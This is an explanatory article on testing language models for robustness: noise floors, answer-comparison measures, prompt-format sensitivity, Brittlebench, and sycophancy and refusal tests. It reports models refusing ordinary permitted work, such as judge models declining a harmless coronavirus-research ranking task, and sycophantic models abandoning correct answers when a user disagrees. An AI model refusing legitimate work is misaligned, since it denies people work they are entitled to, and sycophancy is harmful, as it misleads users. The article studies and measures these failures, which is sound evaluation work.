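| Not yet knowable | Friday's number equals next year's rainy days | 0.36–0.74 |
| Invented entity | Friday's number equals the number of schools in an invented town | 0.33–0.67 |
| Impossible premise | Oliver gives away 250 of his 190 kiwis | 0.07–0.47 |

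On impossible premises, three of the models scored 0.07–0.08, and only Phi-4 mini reached 0.47. They usually did the calculation and gave a number. Average accuracy across all seven families also fell sharply at level 5, to 65% for o4-mini. This was largely because the impossible premises are all at that level, so the drop doesn't show that the models failed once edits became severe enough.

The low scores may partly reflect the set-up. The prompt included an instruction to give a final numerical answer, which could have made the models less likely to refuse. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, also graded the responses, and nobody compared its grades with human judgements.

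Refusing is also not always right. If a 300-year-old gardener plants 4 trees a day for 5 days, the premise is impossible but the answer is still 20. An invented word can be harmless in one problem and make another unsolvable, as with the "sprat" birds in *FLUKE*. A tester should therefore expect a refusal only if the edit leaves the requested number undefined. If a strange premise doesn't affect the calculation, a model could reasonably give the number and mention the oddity.

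A test also needs similar answerable problems, such as "44 kiwis" alongside "some kiwis", so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

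## What counts as the same behaviour when a model answers in free text?

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a program can check whether f(x) and f(x′) are equal. That check is too strict for a language model that writes its own answers, because two good answers can have few words in common. If a user asks why the sky is blue, the model might explain that air scatters blue light more than red, or that shorter wavelengths spread out more in the atmosphere. It might also give different answers to the same question on different days. An invariance test for free text therefore needs a definition of "same" that ignores harmless differences, and an estimate of how much the answers vary when the question is unchanged.

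### How HELM limited the problem

HELM, a benchmark from 2022, compared 30 language models on 16 core tasks. It measured robustness by making mild edits to items, such as misspellings and changes of capitalisation, and counting a model's worst result on any version of an item. It did this only for classification, question answering and retrieval (finding passages that match a query), and left out long generated texts such as summaries because it is hard to specify in general how an edit should change the reference text.

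HELM had no general procedure for making label-changing edits, so it used the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues had published, which covered only two of its core tasks, BoolQ and IMDb. On IMDb, the score of GLM-130B, one of the most accurate models, fell by more than 8%.

Some of the remaining tasks had free-text answers, including NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories. There, the score of a model with 530 billion parameters fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when only its lowest score across the versions of each item counted. HELM scored these answers by the words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in new words could lose points. Taking the lowest of several scores also captures variation unrelated to the edits. The drop is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't cleanly measure how often the edits made the model wrong.

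### Ways to compare two answers

A tester can compare two free-text answers with each other, or grade each against a reference and compare the grades. The usual measures work for both:

| Measure | Two answers count as the same if | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer | The final number, letter or name matches | Misses a correct answer in an unexpected format |
| Exact match | Every character matches | Treats almost any rewording as a change |
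| Word overlap | They share enough words | Overlooks a single word that reverses the meaning |
| Embedding similarity | Their vectors point in nearly the same direction | Scores opposite claims on one subject as similar |
| Model as judge | Another language model considers them equivalent | May change its verdict with the wording, the order or the run |

Word overlap can give a wrong answer a high score and a correct answer a low one. Suppose the reference answer is "He moved to London". The answer "He never moved to London" contains all four reference words and one extra, so its precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/4. The usual F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89, even though the answer means the opposite. "The British capital" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

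Embedding similarity is high for many rewordings, so Kilov and colleagues could use it for MORPH-1K's lists of moral features. But "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" are likely to have close vectors too, because they concern the same subject and differ in one word, even though they give opposite instructions. Averaging over many sentences can also hide a change in the one sentence that matters.

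Whether a model looks robust can depend on how its answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and the format of the options. For multiple-choice questions, they first used log-likelihood scoring, where the model writes nothing and a program picks the option the model assigns the highest probability to. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model instead wrote an answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

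The ranking of four open models also became much more stable between templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. Careful rules can work equally well if a program can check whether two answers are equivalent. On competition maths problems, where the program recognised different forms of the same expression, the correlation was 0.96 with either method.

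Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring, but their own human check suggests a more limited conclusion. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, in all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. The share was 48% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while individual answers change, because about as many become right as become wrong.

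Using a judge model adds errors. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. The median was 4–6%, so verdicts were fairly consistent for most pairs but close to random for a few. The answers were deliberately similar in quality, which made the task hard, and Yagubyan shuffled their order, so some of the variation comes from a preference for the answer shown first. Comparing a short answer with a known correct one is an easier task.

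None of these measures is right for every test, so before choosing one, the tester has to write down which properties of the answer must stay the same. If users need the correct dose of a medicine, the tester should extract the dose from each answer and compare the doses. If users need a polite reply to a complaint, comparing the proposed solutions isn't enough, because two replies can propose the same solution when only one of them is polite.

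### The noise floor

The baseline that Cho and colleagues got by running unedited inputs twice is also called a noise floor. Suppose a tester runs 200 questions twice, then does the same for an edited version of each question, and grades every answer as right or wrong:

| Comparison | Questions with different grades |
|---|---|
| Original, run twice | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Edited version, run twice | 16 of 200 (8%) |
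| Original and edited version, one run of each | 30 of 200 (15%) |

The average noise floor is 7%, so the edit accounts for 15 − 7 = 8 percentage points and chance accounts for the other 7. Without the repeats, a tester would have reported 15%.

The subtraction has an exact meaning. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and p′ the probability after the edit. Two runs of the original get different grades with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the edited version with probability 2p′(1 − p′). One run of each gets different grades with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). If we subtract the average of the first two from the third, we get

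p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] = (p − p′)²

The 8 points are therefore the average of (p − p′)² over all questions. The edit may have completely reversed the result for 8% of the questions, or it may have moved every probability by about 0.28, since 0.28² ≈ 0.08. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to run individual questions many times.

Setting a model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most probable next token, doesn't guarantee a low noise floor. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran 150 tasks ten times each at this setting. In each task, a model had to call the right software functions with the right arguments. For three models, only 0.7–2.7% of the tasks changed between success and failure across the runs. But in *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed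 between two runs that should have been identical. An agent takes many steps, and a small difference early on can affect every later step.

Chen and colleagues also tried four harmless variants of the prompt, such as collapsing extra spaces or adding a reminder to use the available functions. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 80–82% of cases with each variant. The spread of the differences implies that about 3–4% of outcomes differed between any two variants, although few outcomes changed when the prompt stayed the same. The wording therefore had an effect that the average scores don't show.

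A noise floor can also be too high for the subtraction to be useful. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 judge models decide the same items under two differently worded instructions, and repeated each instruction to see how often a judge agreed with itself. When rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku gave the same rating to 99.8% of the items on a repeat but only 79.2% after a rewording, so the wording clearly mattered. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating to 67.0% on a repeat and 61.6% after a rewording. Its much smaller gap doesn't mean it is more robust, because its ratings already changed so often on a repeat that a rewording had less room to reduce agreement further. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

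When comparing average scores, a tester should treat the difference between two single runs as real only if it exceeds about 1.96·σ·√2, where σ is the standard deviation of the score between repeated runs. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting in images, uses this rule. With its ordinary prompts, σ was 2.22 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could be due to chance.

Repeating the prompts doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the total noise into prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In the example with 200 questions, two runs of the original disagreed on 6%, so the prediction variance is half of that, 0.03. If accuracy is 80%, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the data variance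 is 0.13. Running every question ten times and averaging would reduce the total only to 0.13 + 0.003 = 0.133, which would shrink the margin of error for accuracy by about 9%. Repeats are essential for interpreting changed answers, but a precise estimate of average accuracy mostly requires more questions.

### Sensitivity to the format of the prompt

Sclar and colleagues made prompt format a well-known problem by varying only the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts. According to Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, they found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. The scoring may have contributed to that extreme case, as it did for Gemma 2. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) reports a similar effect on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model OPT-175B scored 79.1% when it saw each possible ending separately,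 but 30.2% when it saw all the endings together after five solved examples.

There is usually no single best format for a tester to adopt. Sadrieh tested four models and found that one template was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the interaction between wording and example, meaning that a wording that helped with one question hurt with another.

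### How Brittlebench separates brittleness from difficulty

*Brittlebench* applies harmless edits to eight existing benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. There are four groups of edits: changes to words, such as typos and split words; padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and paraphrases by GPT-4o. This table gives the average loss of accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most damaging edit in each group:

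| Model | Changed words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, and some of the edits were severe. The default typo setting, for example, alters each word with a probability of 50%. The results therefore don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose from an occasional typo. Still, they show that garbled words can affect even large models, and that adding five characters to each end of a prompt can badly affect a small one.

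A single type of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though two models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change. Padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the rankings most.

The main idea of *Brittlebench* is to separate unstable answers from hard questions. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance over all questions and all versions has two parts:

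Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions, which is large if the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. V_prompt is the variance between versions of the same question, averaged over questions. The brittleness score is V_prompt / Var(Y).

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in four versions. It gets two questions right in every version, one wrong in every version, and the fourth right in half of its versions. The variance within the fourth question is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so V_prompt = 0.25/4 = 0.0625. Overall accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.234. Brittleness is 0.0625/0.234 ≈ 27%.

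Now suppose a second model always gets three questions right and is equally unstable on the fourth. V_prompt is still 0.0625, but the total variance falls to 0.875 × 0.125 ≈ 0.109, so brittleness rises to 57%. The second model is more accurate and just as stable, yet its brittleness score is twice as high. A reader should therefore look at V_prompt itself as well as its share of the total variance.

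Brittleness was around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. It was more than half on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on GPQA. *Brittlebench* attributes this to models having reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks, so the remaining differences between them are in robustness. Guessing could also explain it, especially for small models on GPQA, since a model that doesn't know the answer may choose a different option after any edit.

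The team ran each prompt only once, so V_prompt includes run-to-run variation. The team acknowledges that the score is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the edits. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its accuracy, but the average loss from the edits fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The paraphrases did the least damage to most models, and for Llama 3.1 70B even the worst kind left average accuracy unchanged. GPT-5, however, lost 5.7 points. Most models may be good at understanding rewordings, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by turning unusual phrasing into standard language or into text that models handle better. *Brittlebench* can't show which explanation is right, although it cites a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which instructions paraphrased by people did lower performance. A tester who wants to know how a model copes with real users should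 include rewordings by people, because paraphrases by a model may leave out the awkward ones.

### When the user states an opinion or an expertise

Even with a perfect measure of sameness, we would have to decide which parts of an answer should stay the same. The next table shows the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with different remarks added.

| Added remark | The fact stated | The rest of the answer |
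|---|---|---|
| "I think it's Sydney." | Canberra | May correct the user |
| "I think it's Canberra." | Canberra | May confirm the user's answer |
| "I teach geography." | Canberra | May be more technical |
| "Sorry, I meant New South Wales." | Sydney | Answers the new question |

A sycophancy test is an invariance test in which only the fact stated in the answer has to stay the same. The tester asks a question with and without the user's mistaken opinion and counts how often a correct answer becomes wrong. This count needs a noise floor too. Suppose a model gets 180 questions right, and 24 of these answers become wrong when the user disagrees. If 6 become wrong when the same questions are repeated without the opinion, the opinion accounts for about 18 of 180, or 10%. In 2025, Irpan and colleagues made Gemini 2.5 Flash less sycophantic by training it on such pairs of prompts. The matching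 directional test uses remarks that should change the answer, such as the one about New South Wales.

When a user states their expertise, the expected behaviour is partly a policy decision. A doctor who asks about a drug may want technical terms and no general warnings, while a patient may need the terms and risks explained. The facts should be equally accurate for both. However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jin and colleagues, *Prompt Privilege*, in which prompts in an expert's style could get better answers than less literate versions of the same request. A test that measured only the overall similarity of answers would not distinguish this fault from a legitimate change of style.

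Dialect raises the same issue. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" asks whether a model should reply in the user's variety of English or in one standard variety for everyone, and leaves the question open. A developer who has chosen a policy can test whether the model follows it, but the meaning of a user's question doesn't determine which policy is right.

Researchers sometimes make such decisions without saying so. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, rewrote each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways and had a judge model score the responses from 1 to 100. They describe all five of their rewriting strategies as semantically equivalent, but one adds ambiguity with words like "roughly". If a user asks for roughly 200 words instead of 200, a response of 215 words becomes acceptable.

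Xie and colleagues also found that instructions with higher average scores had more stable scores, which they call a scaling law. Part of this pattern comes from the scoring scale, because an average close to 100 leaves little room for variation. Still, scoring each response for quality has an advantage over comparing responses with each other, because a formal and a casual reply can both get full marks.

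### When the model should answer and when it should refuse

For some prompts, the behaviour that matters is whether the model helps at all. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A safe prompt might ask how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a running program, while an unsafe counterpart would ask how to kill a person. Other safe prompts use violent figures of speech or ask about historical events.

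In a directional test that pairs a safe prompt with an unsafe one, the model should answer the first and refuse the second, so it can't do well by always refusing or always answering. The wording of a refusal doesn't matter, so the tester can label each response as a full answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal. That makes free text almost as easy to compare as a classifier's output. Partial refusals are the harder cases, for example when a model objects to the word "kill" and then explains how to stop the program.

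Needless refusals still occur in ordinary work. In one of four tasks, Bellibatlu and colleagues asked their judge models to choose the more relevant of two passages from coronavirus research. Claude Sonnet declined in 24.7% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5.1%, while the other 23 models practically never did. Neither declined on the other three tasks. The subject, a dangerous virus, may have triggered the refusals, although the task only required reading published research. A tester could check this by keeping the task the same and replacing the passages with similar ones about a harmless subject.

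The boundary between safe and unsafe also depends on the developer's policy. Most people would agree about the Python process, but a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller could come from a worried parent, a nurse or someone at risk of suicide. A developer might want the model to give the information, to give it with advice on where to get help, or to ask why the user needs to know. Once the developer has chosen, a tester can write pairs to match, such as the same question with and without a sign that the user is in danger. The model might then be expected to change from a plain answer to one that offers help, and a test that labels responses only as "answer" or "refuse" would miss that change.
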